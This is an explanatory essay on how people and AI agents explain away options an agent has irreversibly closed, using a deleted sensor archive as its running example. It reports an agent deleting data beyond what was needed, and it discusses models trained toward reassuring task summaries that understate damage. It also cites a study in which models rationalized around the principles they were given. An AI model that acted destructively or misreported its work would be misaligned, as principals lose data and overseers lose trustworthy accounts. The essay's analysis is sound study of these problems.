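# How developers, operators and AI agents explain away the options an agent has closed

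## What is lost when an AI agent acts irreversibly, and who explains it afterwards

An AI agent is software in which a language model issues commands that change files, databases, accounts and messages, often over many steps and with little supervision. Agents sometimes take actions that nobody can undo, and these remove options that a person or company had before. The people who built or ran the agent then have reasons to say that nothing of value was lost, and the agent may say the same if asked. Such statements are sometimes true. Telling which are true requires estimating the loss and knowing something about who is speaking and what they stand to gain.

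The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts and whose options it may close. The developer is the company that built the model or the agent product. The operator is the person or company that deploys the agent and gives it access and instructions. One company can fill two of these roles. For example, a manufacturer that runs an agent on its own servers is both operator and principal. Even then, the employee who set the agent up and the directors who answer for the data may want different things from an inquiry.

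Suppose a manufacturer keeps several years of sensor recordings from its machines, with no plans to reuse them. An agent told to clear storage finds a large folder that no one has opened for a long time and deletes it. Later an engineer says the recordings could have trained a system to detect faults.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when agents should hold back from acting, contrasts a chatbot's informational failures, which a reader can notice and discard, with an agent's operational failures, whose effects outlast the conversation. An irreversible step early in a task also limits what can be corrected later in that task.

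### What makes an action irreversible

An action is irreversible if it leaves the principal unable to take some course of action that was open before, or makes that course prohibitively difficult or expensive. The lost course of action is called a foreclosed option. This definition is more useful than the literal one, which covers every loss. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time is linear.

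Options are usually closed for practical reasons, and rarely because recovery is physically impossible. The contents of a deleted file often stay on the disk until other data overwrite them, and a forensic laboratory may be able to read them. The option may still be closed because nobody kept a copy, the backup has expired, recovery would take six weeks when the decision is due on Friday, or the laboratory would charge more than the files are worth.

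*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have saved the prior state in full, the acting party must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. The paper uses these conditions to define five classes of agent action, which are illustrated here with examples from a storage agent.

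| Class | What recovery takes | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since no outside state changed | The agent lists the folder's contents |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved state that no outsider has seen | The agent edits a settings file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a bounded cost, to an acceptable equivalent | The agent cancels a storage plan that the company can renew for a fixed fee |
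| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort | The agent deletes the folder, and only the backup provider's staff can restore it |
| R4, irreversible | No recall or compensation is possible | The agent deletes the folder, and no copy exists |

The classes describe what the acting party can undo with its existing authority, so the company may still be able to reverse an R3 action with a phone call. Assigning the classes also takes a good deal of judgment. Sufi reviewed a sample of the draft labels with AI assistance and gave 148 ratings, of which 75 matched the draft and 67 put the action in a less recoverable class. These ratings were mostly proposed by a machine and approved by one coauthor, so they are little evidence of which labels are right, but they show how much room there is to disagree about whether an action was reversible at all.

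When an operator says "we can always roll back," undoing the agent's action may still fail to recover lost work, or may erase other work. When Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the text in the Chromium and Firefox versions they tested but left the box empty in Safari. In their file experiments, restoring a whole file from a snapshot removed the agent's edit but also erased whatever a colleague had written since.

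*Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly sorts agent actions by how hard they are to undo: those that leave nothing to undo, those that can be reversed exactly and usually easily, those that can be compensated for only with some unavoidable loss, and those that cannot be compensated for. The paper's main proposition follows directly from these definitions. Once an agent has taken an action that cannot be reversed exactly, a better prompt, planner or model cannot reduce the loss. Only a change to the tools beforehand could have reduced it, and afterwards only the account of the loss can be revised.

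### A simple estimate of the loss

The estimate multiplies three factors for each foreclosed option and adds up the results:

expected loss = Σ (r × u × g)

Reachability, r, is the probability that the principal could still have used the option had the agent not acted. Use probability, u, is the probability that the principal would have used the option, given that it was reachable. Gain, g, is how much more the option, if used, would have been worth to the principal than the next best alternative.

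For the sensor archive, let r = 0.8, to allow for a one-in-five chance that a failing disk or an unreadable format would have spoiled the recordings anyway. Let u = 0.15, since nobody had plans for them. Let g = $200,000, the advantage of training a fault detector on the archive over the best substitute, such as paying for new recordings. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.15 × $200,000 = $24,000. These numbers are invented, but an investigator could look into what each one represents.

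The wording "given that it was reachable" prevents double counting. If an operator argues that no engineer would have used the archive because no one could open the files, that argument should lower r but not u. When two options exclude each other, such as the company selling the archive outright or keeping it for itself, their use probabilities cannot add up to more than one.

Three common excuses each push one factor toward zero: "the archive was worthless" lowers g, "nobody would have used it" lowers u, and "we could never have got at it anyway" lowers r. Because the factors multiply, lowering any one of them far enough makes the calculated loss small. Changing u from 0.15 to 0.01, for example, reduces the loss from $24,000 to $1,600 even if g and r stay the same. Smaller reductions to all three at once compound.

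The estimate leaves out the value of learning more before deciding, which environmental economists call option value. It also leaves out whatever the agent achieved by acting. If clearing the folder saved the company $30,000 in storage fees, an operator could fairly say that the deletion was worth it on these numbers, but not that there was no loss, because the estimated loss is still $24,000.

### Rationalization and its neighbours

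*Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) describes rationalization as the reverse of rational action, in which a person uses beliefs and desires to work out what to do. Someone rationalizing has already acted, and then concocts the beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible. When an agent acts irreversibly, the definition also needs to cover bystanders, such as the operator, who explain an act they did not take. Here, a rationalization is a justification that someone puts together after an act and that presents the act as better grounded than it was. The speaker may believe the justification, and it may be true.

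Say the agent deleted the archive because the folder was large and old, and the operator explains a week later that the recordings were too noisy to train anything. If nobody had looked at the noise before the deletion, and the operator reached for it because a harmless deletion was the welcome answer, this is a rationalization. Other accounts can use exactly the same words:

- An operator who knows that the recordings were clean is lying. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, exclude deliberate lies from rationalization, because a rationalizer must at least weakly and temporarily accept the reasons on offer.
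- An operator who checked the wrong folder and reports its noise in good faith has made an honest mistake.
- If the agent measured the noise and deleted the files on that ground, the operator is giving a correct explanation.
- If a retention policy dated last March says that noisy recordings go after two years, the justification was available beforehand and the operator is only citing it.

People often believe something first and look for reasons later, and Schwitzgebel and Ellis regard this as frequently legitimate. On their account, it becomes rationalization when a distorting factor such as self-interest makes the conclusion attractive and then biases the search for reasons, but is never given as one of them. They offer two diagnostic tests. The first is whether the speaker would have stayed about as confident without these reasons, either finding others or giving up on justification.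 The second is whether the reasons would have seemed good enough if the speaker had not preferred the conclusion. An operator who cites noise, then file formats, then lack of demand as each claim fails appears to be rationalizing by the first test. Neither test is conclusive, and a habitual rationalizer will sometimes hit on sound reasons. A finding that the operator rationalized therefore does not show that the loss was large, and someone still has to examine r, u and g.

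Cushman argues that rationalization is useful on average. Habits, instincts and social norms carry information that people have never put into words, and inventing reasons for habitual acts is a way to extract it. An administrator's habit of purging old folders may reflect years of seeing them go unused, and the reason made up afterwards may capture some of that experience. Cushman grants that rationalization does harm when the act was simply a mistake. A person who wants cookies, thinks they are in the kitchen and walks to the living room gains nothing by deciding that they never wanted cookies. By the same logic, a company that deletes its archive by mistake and concludes that archives are worthless becomes more likely to delete another.

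### Motivated reasoning

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review of several decades of psychological experiments, gives the standard account of how preferences shape conclusions. Kunda defines motivation as any wish, desire or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. People who want to be accurate use the methods they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular answer use the memories, beliefs and rules most likely to produce it. Kunda's term covers both, but the relevant sense here is the narrower and now more common one, in which the reasoner already wants a conclusion and argues toward it by stressing support and playing down objections.

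According to Kunda, people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find enough material to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They don't notice that their search for this material is one-sided. In one experiment Kunda reviews, subjects who were asked whether they were extraverted recalled more extraverted things about themselves than subjects who were asked whether they were introverted. Similarly, people asked in a meeting whether an archive was useful may well remember different things about it than people asked whether it was junk.

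Accountability apparently reduces bias only if people expect it before they see the evidence. Subjects who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their judgments to others showed less bias, but telling them after they had seen the evidence made no difference, even though they had not yet given a judgment.

Kunda calls the case for this mechanism "by no means ironclad", since most of the evidence is indirect. An older objection is that people reach flattering conclusions because their prior beliefs make those conclusions plausible, with no wish involved. Kunda answers partly by citing experiments in which subjects stopped shifting their attitudes to fit their past behaviour once a tranquilizer had blocked their physiological arousal. Prior beliefs alone do not explain that result. The objection still largely applies to a single incident, however. A storage engineer who has watched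 a hundred archives go unread may put u at 0.01 with nothing at stake, so a low estimate by itself is weak evidence of a motive.

### Why unnamed options are the most exposed

Existing records limit what people can say when they need a case that would satisfy an outsider. If the sales team had quoted $150,000 last spring for a licence to the sensor archive, an operator who now called the archive worthless would have to explain the quotation. In fact, nobody had quoted a price or listed the archive's possible uses. Training a fault detector was an unnamed option, meaning a foreclosed option that no one had listed or valued before the agent acted. The operator can therefore call the archive worthless without contradicting an earlier figure.

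The sum also omits any option that no one names. For example, the recordings might have supported a warranty claim against a machine supplier, with r = 0.8, u = 0.02 and g = $500,000. Including that claim adds $8,000 and brings the total to $32,000. If no one thinks of the claim, the estimate stays at $24,000 and looks complete.

The agent's records may not help much. *Designing for Doubt* notes that agents typically proceed silently, without logging the assumptions they made to fill a gap or giving a human a chance to step in. An action log, the record of executed commands that the surrounding software keeps, would show the deletion and the folder's name, but not what the recordings could have been used for. Because there are no earlier figures for their value, an injured party is also free to think up valuable uses after the event, so the missing information does not favour only one side.

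### Who gains from a low estimate

The developer may face claims for damages and has more customers to win, which is easier after reporting that "the agent removed some unused files" than after reporting a $24,000 loss. The operator may owe the principal compensation under a contract, and the employee who granted the permission to delete usually has a job to protect. Even the principal's side can have a reason to play down the loss, if the manager who approved the agent also writes the report on it. These incentives don't show that any particular account is wrong.

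An agent has no salary or legal bill, but training can influence its explanations in a comparable way. Developers shape models partly by scoring their outputs and reinforcing the ones that score well. If graders prefer a reassuring summary of a finished task to an admission of damage, the model will become more reassuring. A model's "motive" therefore means a measurable tendency in its justifications, which changes when the reward changes. The term implies nothing about whether the model feels anything.

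Howe and Carroll (2025) measured such a tilt in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small language model, in separate runs that rewarded different habits, such as complying with harmful requests, recommending the safe choice over the risky one, or doing the reverse. They then gave each model written principles that demanded the opposite of its training. Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the principles less and less, and a larger model rated their reasoning as increasingly motivated. One author checked 50 of these ratings by hand and came within one point, on a five-point scale, in 46. Models trained toward safety and models trained toward risk both argued their way around the contrary instruction. In one case the principles asked for the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate payoff and said of the larger, later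 one that "I may not even need it in a year", which is an argument for a low u.

Howe and Carroll distinguish this from faithfulness, which is whether an explanation names the factors that produced the behaviour. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering, can accurately record reasoning that was biased toward a conclusion.

The evidence is narrow, since the study used one small model and ran each experiment once. The main set-up asked the model for its preferred answer before taking it through the principles, which seems likely to encourage justification after the fact, and a stricter prompt produced a less regular trend. None of the models had destroyed anything. They were arguing about choices they had not yet made, so applying these results to an agent's account of an archive it has already deleted requires some extrapolation.

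## How people come to think less of an option once it is gone

People often think less of something after they have given it up or lost it. The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, a theory the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. Dissonance is the discomfort people feel when two of their thoughts, or a thought and an act, conflict. According to the theory, people try to get rid of this discomfort, often by changing one of the thoughts.

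In the sensor archive example, a manager gives an agent permission to clear storage, and the agent deletes the recordings. The manager would then believe both "I run this system well" and "I let it destroy something useful", which is uncomfortable. Nobody can bring the recordings back, so the second belief is easier to change. The manager would look for reasons to think the archive had little value, and would tend to remember the months when a sensor was broken rather than the years when everything worked. The manager would end up sincerely believing that the archive was never worth much, and would give lower figures for g and u than before the deletion.

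Psychologists have fairly good evidence that people seem to find an option less appealing after rejecting it, but much weaker evidence that discomfort is the cause.

### Brehm's household goods

*Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (Brehm, 1956) reports the experiment that most later work builds on. Brehm asked 225 students at the University of Minnesota to rate eight goods, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. Most of the students could then keep one of two goods as payment. The experimenter boxed the chosen item, tied it with string and put it with the student's belongings to make the choice look final. The student then rated all eight goods again, with the goods out of sight.

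The experimenter secretly picked the pairs. Some students had a close choice between goods they had rated about one point apart, while others had an easy choice between goods two or three points apart. Before rating the goods again, the students also read short reports on four of them. For about half of the choosers, these four included the two they had chosen between.

After a close choice, students' ratings of the rejected item fell by 0.66 points if they had read no report on it and by 0.41 points if they had. After an easy choice, the corresponding falls were 0.24 and zero, and neither was distinguishable from chance. These figures allow for the tendency of extreme ratings to drift back toward the average. Thirty other students received one item as a gift instead of choosing, and their rating of it did not change on the same measure, so merely owning something did not seem to make it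 more attractive.

Brehm's explanation is that rejecting an option nearly as good as the chosen one creates more dissonance, because the chooser must do without its many merits. If this carries over to options closed by AI agents, a manager who hesitated before allowing the deletion may judge the loss less accurately than one who always thought the folder was junk.

Another 30 students happened to choose between similar goods, such as the toaster and the coffee-maker, and their ratings of the rejected item did not clearly fall. Brehm suggests that people give up little when the two options share most of their merits. But these students were split into groups of 4 to 11, so the result is weak evidence at best.

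### How noisy ratings imitate a change of mind

Brehm left out 48 students who chose the item they had rated lower. Chen and Risen (2010) argue in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that sorting people by what they chose can produce the same pattern even if nobody changes their mind.

Their argument starts from the fact that a rating only roughly measures how much someone likes a thing. A student who fills in the form quickly may give the toaster a 6 and the lamp a 5 despite preferring the lamp. The student's later choice and second rating both give some evidence of this preference, so they will tend to agree whether or not choosing had any effect.

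Suppose 100 people all rate the toaster a 6 and the lamp a 5 the first time, but 75 of them prefer the toaster by more than their ratings suggest, and the other 25 prefer the lamp. Everyone picks the item they prefer, and everyone's second rating is accurate. These numbers are invented, but about a quarter of people in such experiments do choose the item they rated lower.

| | 75 people who prefer the toaster | 25 people who prefer the lamp |
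|---|---|---|
| First rating | Toaster 6, lamp 5 | Toaster 6, lamp 5 |
| Choice | Toaster | Lamp |
| Second rating, equal to true liking | Toaster 6.5, lamp 4.5 | Toaster 4.5, lamp 6.5 |
| Apparent fall of the rejected item | 0.5 | 1.5 |

No one in this example has changed their mind, yet the rejected item's average rating appears to fall in both groups. If the researcher drops the 25 people who chose the lamp, as Brehm would have, the rating still appears to fall by 0.5. A control group of 100 similar people who never choose would show no change, because their average ratings stay at 6 and 5. The comparison would look like clear evidence that choosing changes preferences.

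Brehm checked the 48 students left out and reported that their ratings also moved in the direction the theory predicts. This does not answer the objection, because the 25 lamp-choosers in the example show an even larger apparent change. The correction for drifting ratings doesn't answer it either, because Brehm estimated the drift from goods that were not part of a choice.

The same mistake is easier to see in Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007), which tested four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys with stickers and sweets. Chen and Risen criticise the study using an example with fruit. Someone who rates an apple, a banana and a cherry equally picks the apple over the banana, and then has to choose between the banana and the cherry. If the person has even slight preferences, only three orderings put the apple above the banana: apple-banana-cherry, apple-cherry-banana and cherry-apple-banana. The cherry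 beats the banana in two of the three, so only about one person in three should take the banana, even if preferences are perfectly stable. A preference for the cherry therefore does not by itself show that rejecting the banana made it less attractive. In the study, 37 per cent of the children took the option they had rejected, compared with 53 per cent of the children who had made no earlier choice.

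Chen and Risen tested their argument by varying when people made the choice. They had 80 people rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made the choice before the second ranking, and half made it after. They measured "spread", the number of places the chosen print rose plus the number the rejected print fell.

The average spread was 2.20 places for people who made their choice between the rankings and 1.75 for people who made it afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing cannot have caused the 1.75 spread, since these people had not yet chosen and did not know that they would have to.

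Chen and Risen ran a second experiment because people in the first, who made a dozen choices but would receive only one poster, may have had little to rationalize. The 100 people in the second experiment expected to receive the print they picked. The spread was 1.94 when choosing could have affected it and 0.94 when it could not. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Choosing may have had some effect, but about half of the spread appeared without it.

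Chen and Risen also offer a general proof that stable preferences will produce spread, but Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that the theorem is incorrect as stated, although it holds in a particular case. They also point out that other researchers have found spread in designs that should be free of the flaw, such as ones where people choose blind. The problem with Brehm's design remains, because the spread that Chen and Risen measured before any choice doesn't depend on the proof.

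The same sorting happens in companies. Managers who let an agent delete old folders probably placed little value on them, on average, to begin with. If they rate the folders as low in value after the deletion, they may be reporting an opinion they already held. To find out whether the deletion changed their opinion, an investigator would need to compare them with managers who gave the same permission but whose agents have not yet deleted anything.

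### What remains after the correction

Researchers responded by designing experiments that avoid the artefact, for example by asking people in the control group what they would have chosen. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.40 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If two groups with bell-shaped scores differ by 0.40, about 66 per cent of the higher group score above the average of the lower one.

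This is good evidence that choosing does change preferences a little. The studies were small, with about 51 participants on average, and small studies are more likely to be published if they find an effect. Enisman and colleagues looked for signs of this bias and found none.

The effect may not extend to every kind of option. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021), a large online experiment with real incentives and an analysis plan fixed in advance, found no support for an effect of mere choice in decisions under risk. This is a reason for caution in applying the effect to business losses, because a company's archive is more like a risky investment than an art print, and people may have less room to revise their opinion of an investment than of a picture.

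### Discomfort, or the effect of making the case

The other main test of dissonance theory is induced compliance, in which researchers get people to write in favor of something they oppose. According to the theory, people who feel free to refuse cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they reduce the discomfort of contradicting themselves by moving toward the view they argued for. People who are told to write it have an excuse and should move less.

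Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based their procedure on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which found a very large effect (d = 2.40) with only 30 participants. They recruited 4,898 people and kept 3,822 for the main analysis. Most were students asked to write in favour of higher tuition fees at their own university. One group was told it could refuse, a second was simply told to write, and a third could refuse but wrote instead about policies that a future committee should examine.

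The students who were told they could refuse felt much freer than those who were told to write, averaging 6.50 against 4.44 on a nine-point scale. Yet the two groups did not detectably differ in their support for higher fees, which averaged 2.60 in the free group and 2.66 in the instructed group on another nine-point scale (d = −0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04). Both groups were more favourable than the students who wrote about other policies, who averaged 2.14 (d = 0.26 for the comparison with the free group).

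The students moved toward the position they had argued for whether or not they had been free to refuse, although many dissonance theorists had considered that freedom essential. Vaidis and colleagues also asked the students how they had felt while writing. Those who argued for higher fees reported feeling more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote about other policies, as the theory predicts.

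However, this discomfort did not seem to cause the change in attitude. When the researchers controlled for discomfort, the gap between the free group and the students who wrote about other policies grew from 0.46 to 0.51 points. It should have shrunk if discomfort explained it. Within the free group, the students who felt most uncomfortable were the least favourable to higher fees, though that may only mean that the strongest opponents of fees disliked the task most. Still, the results fit poorly with the tranquilizer experiments that Kunda cites, in which blocking people's arousal stopped their attitudes from shifting.

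Vaidis and colleagues consider the simpler explanation that people partly persuade themselves when they spend a few minutes thinking of arguments for a policy. They cannot rule this out, but they think dissonance better explains the discomfort.

For an investigator, it matters which explanation is right. If people persuade themselves by producing arguments, asking someone to write a defence of the deletion could lower that person's opinion of what was deleted, even if they had no part in deleting it. For example, an engineer asked by the manufacturer's director to list reasons why the recordings were dispensable may come away thinking less of the archive. A more neutral request, such as a list of everything the recordings could and could not have been used for, seems less likely to do this, though Vaidis and colleagues did not test it.

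### When a choice is final

Brehm's students and most of the people in later experiments gave up something they could have kept. An agent's irreversible action also removes any chance to reconsider. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, tested the effect of losing that chance.

Researchers offered Harvard students a short course in photography. Each student took 12 photographs on campus, made large prints of two of them, and had to give one print up. The researchers told some students that they could swap the prints within the next few days. They told others that the print they gave up would go to England immediately and that they could never exchange it.

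Several days later, the students who could not swap had grown fonder of the print they kept, relative to the one they gave up, than the students who could swap had. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the groups were small, with 13 students who could not swap and 12 who could. Gilbert and Ebert left out one other student, the only one who asked for an exchange. A separate group of 30 students predicted how much they would like their prints, and expected the chance to swap to make no difference.

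Because the students knew the rules before they chose, those with no second chance may have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert addressed this in a second experiment by telling students the rules only after they had chosen. Sixty students ranked nine art posters, picked either their third or their fourth choice to take home, and then learned whether they could exchange it during the next month. Half predicted how they would rank the posters after 15 minutes, and the other half ranked them again. Among those who ranked them again, the chosen poster rose by an average of 0.71 places for the 14 students who could not exchange it and fell by 0.07 places for the 15 who could (p = 0.05 for the difference).

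The artefact that Chen and Risen describe probably doesn't explain this second result. Everyone had made a choice, and those who could reverse it were picked at random, so noisy rankings should affect both groups about equally. The bigger weaknesses are the small groups and p-values close to the significance threshold. The experiments also provide little evidence about how people rated the lost item. The photography students compared one print with the other, so the change could have come from liking the kept print more, the lost print less, or both. The reported result of the poster experiment covers only the poster the student chose.

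Gilbert and Ebert propose that people first try to change an outcome they dislike, and change how they feel about it only when this fails. Someone bored on a date looks for a different person next time, while someone bored with their spouse is more likely to decide that dull people can be kind. They also cite studies closer to the case of a lost option, such as the finding that school leavers become acutely aware of a college's weaknesses once they learn that it has rejected them. But people tend to get angry when someone only threatens to take away a choice they still have.

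An investigator should therefore note when people gave their opinions. Suppose the backup provider needs two weeks to find out whether it can restore the archived recordings. If Gilbert and Ebert are right, an engineer who wants them back will press for them during those two weeks, and will start to see their faults after the provider reports that they are gone. Both opinions may be sincere, but the earlier one may be too favorable, since someone trying to get something back has a reason to praise it.

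### Why a lack of complaint is weak evidence

An operator may defend closing an option by pointing out that nobody on the principal's side has complained. This is weaker evidence than it seems if the people who lost the option have come to think less of it since.

Suppose that people who have suffered no loss complain 5 per cent of the time, and that an investigator starts out thinking a serious loss is as likely as not. If people who have suffered a serious loss complain 80 per cent of the time, silence should lower the investigator's probability of a serious loss from 50 to about 17 per cent. If only half of them complain, because some have persuaded themselves that they did not need the option, silence should lower it only to about 34 per cent. These percentages are invented, and no experiment described here measured how often adaptation stops people from complaining.

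People can also stay silent because they don't know what they have lost. The engineer may never have heard of the archive. Others may be busy, or may not want to embarrass the manager who approved the agent. Silence is better evidence when the person knew about the archive, had a use for it and could complain without risk.

Asking the engineer directly does not fully solve the problem, because the engineer's estimates may also fall after the deletion. Suppose the engineer would have put u at 0.15 and g at $200,000 before the deletion, but now says 0.10 and $120,000. With r still at 0.8, the estimated loss drops from $24,000 to $9,600. The engineer has no obvious reason to protect the operator, so an investigator might trust the lower figure too much. The drop could also be reasonable, if the engineer has since learned that new recordings are cheap. To check, the investigator can ask the engineer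 to name something learned since the deletion that would have lowered the estimate even if nothing had been deleted.

Whether no longer wanting an option reduces the actual loss depends on the kind of option. Someone who has truly stopped wanting a poster has arguably lost less by not owning it. But a fault detector is valuable to the manufacturer because of the breakdowns it would prevent, and those cost the same however the engineer feels about the recordings.

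Gilbert and Ebert's results suggest that people are happier with what they have left once they accept that a choice is final, which is a reason to leave such feelings alone. Cushman's point that rationalization can draw useful information out of habits gives less support here, because the agent picked the folder for its size and age, and no one's experience went into the decision. The engineer did not act, so he or she has no habit to learn from.

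The company also has to decide whether its agents may keep deleting old folders. To do so, it needs to know what the archive was worth before anyone had to get used to losing it.

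## The claim that the lost option was worthless

Once the agent has deleted the sensor archive, the operator may say that nobody had plans for the recordings, so the company lost nothing. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The company had no planned use for the archive.
2. Anything without a planned use has no value.
3. Therefore the company lost nothing of value.

The operator can often prove that there were no plans, but things without a planned use can still have value. A factory's managers would object if someone threw away a spare motor, even if they had no date planned for installing it. The value of an archive likewise depends on what people may discover or need later, as well as on what they intend today. In the loss estimate, the missing plan is a reason to lower u, the chance of use, but the operator has used it to set g, the gain from use, to zero.

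### Paying to keep a choice open

Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, gave economists the idea now known as option value. His example is a privately owned park with something unique, such as giant sequoias. The owner charges each visitor the most they would pay, and will close the park if this revenue does not cover the costs. Weisbrod argued that closing could still be a mistake, because people who are not visiting now might pay to be able to visit later, and the owner has no way to charge them. Their willingness to pay is part of the park's value even if they never visit.

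Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, review the debate that followed and list the conditions under which option value is large. Three of them apply to a folder of recordings: people don't know whether they will want it, nothing else could replace it, and restoring it would cost a lot.

The economist Millard Long objected in 1967 that option value was only "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus". Consumer's surplus is how much more a thing is worth to people than what they pay for it. Long argued that Weisbrod had renamed the expected benefit of future visits, so adding option value would count that benefit twice. Reiling and Anderson think the two differ when people are unsure what they will want, but doubt that the difference matters much in practice and note that nobody had managed to measure it. The OECD's *Quasi-option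 value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, adds that the difference depends on how much people dislike risk, can be positive or negative, and seems to be small.

Long's warning applies to the sensor archive, because r × u × g already measures the expected benefit of future use. Weisbrod's park is a good counterexample to the claim that unplanned things are worthless, but it does not justify adding anything to the $24,000.

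### The value of finding out first

Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in the same year, identified a different reason to keep something. Someone who waits may learn a fact that changes the decision, which would be too late to use after an irreversible action. Economists call this advantage of waiting quasi-option value. Unlike Weisbrod's option value, it exists even for a company that is indifferent to risk.

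Suppose deleting the archive now saves the manufacturer $30,000 in storage fees, and deleting it in a year saves $25,000. The archive has a 0.12 chance (the earlier r × u, or 0.8 × 0.15) of proving to be worth $200,000, and otherwise it is worth nothing.

| What the company does | Expected value, in thousands of dollars |
|---|---|
| Deletes the archive now | 30 |
| Keeps it for good | 0.12 × 200 = 24 |
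| Keeps it for a year, learns nothing, then takes the better choice | max(24, 25) = 25 |
| Keeps it for a year, learns what it is worth, then takes the better choice | 0.12 × 200 + 0.88 × 25 = 46 |

If nobody examines the recordings during the year, waiting is worth 25 and deleting now is worth 30, so the company should delete them. If an engineer tests them during the year, the company will keep them if they prove valuable and delete them otherwise, which makes waiting worth 46, so the company should wait.

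Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines quasi-option value as the value of postponing when the decision-maker expects to learn, minus the value of postponing when they do not. For the archive, this is $46,000 − $25,000 = $21,000.

Traeger contrasts this with a measure from the economists Dixit and Pindyck, which compares waiting with the best the company could do if it had to decide now or never. The difference is 46 − 30 = 16. The OECD chapter uses the name quasi-option value for a quantity that also comes to 16 here, so anyone who quotes a figure should say which definition it follows.

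Waiting is better on both measures, but they measure different things. The $21,000 is what learning adds to the value of keeping the archive. The $16,000 is the company's average loss from the agent deleting the archive instead of waiting, after subtracting the storage fees saved. An injured party who added $21,000 to the expected loss of $24,000 and claimed $45,000 would be ignoring those savings. The OECD warns against treating quasi-option value, which measures the benefit of deciding in a better way, as a separate component of what a thing is worth.

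If the company could have waited and tested the recordings, deleting the archive was a mistake, even though the storage savings of $30,000 exceed the expected loss of $24,000. The earlier conclusion that the deletion was worthwhile holds only if the company had to choose on the spot between deleting the archive and keeping it for good.

The result depends on two assumptions that an operator can fairly challenge. One is the 0.12 chance that the archive is valuable. If that chance is p, waiting is worth 25 + 175p, which exceeds 30 only if p is above about 0.029. A storage engineer who puts u at 0.01 would get p = 0.008, and on that estimate the agent was right to delete the folder. The other assumption is that somebody would have found out whether the archive was valuable. If the probability that anyone tests the recordings during the year is q, waiting is worth 25 + 21q, which exceeds 30 only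 if q is above about 0.24. In a company where no one looks at old folders, quasi-option value is close to zero.

There is not much evidence on how large quasi-option value tends to be. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than correctly estimating ordinary values, such as the forests' benefits to other countries. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, the value of waiting a year to learn more was over 75 per cent of the average amount people would pay for the improvement. Waiting can also do harm, for example by giving thieves more time to steal the customers' personal details in a folder.

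### Purposes that nobody named

The calculation so far includes a fault detector, a use someone thought of after the deletion, but not uses that no one has thought of yet. Researchers who study AI agents have a method that may help, because it scores an action without needing a list of what people care about.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, designed it for reinforcement learning, in which software learns to collect as much as it can of a numerical reward. Designers often specify the reward badly. They can correct it later, but the correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed what the right reward would have needed. Turner and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when an action changes how well the agent could pursue other, auxiliary goals:

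penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here s is the current situation, a is the action and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could still collect for auxiliary goal i if it took that step and then pursued goal i as well as possible. The agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where R is the reward for its actual task, scale is the sum of the Qᵢ after doing nothing, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

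Suppose a storage agent has three auxiliary goals, and could achieve 10, 8 and 6 on them if it did nothing. After deleting a folder, it could achieve 4, 8 and 7. The penalty is 6 + 0 + 1 = 7, and the scale is 24. If clearing the space earns a reward of 1 and λ is 0.67, the agent scores 1 − 0.67 × 7/24, or about 0.80. If moving the folder to cheaper storage clears the same space with a penalty of only 1, the agent scores about 0.97 and will prefer to move it.

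Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small simulated rooms. In one, an ordinary agent took the direct route to its goal and pushed a crate into a corner, where it was stuck for good. Agents with the penalty reached the goal without trapping the crate, even though their auxiliary goals were random numbers attached to the possible states of the room. The researchers normally drew 30 random goals but found five were enough.

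The paper argues that random goals work because very different goals depend on the same things. Broken factory equipment gets in the way of nearly everything a factory might make, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often protect the ability to pursue the right one. An investigator could apply this idea by listing many things that manufacturers do with machine data, whether or not this manufacturer had considered them, and counting how many became harder after the deletion. The count would not put a monetary value on the archive, but it would at least show whether the archive had a single conceivable use or dozens.

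### Where the proxy fails

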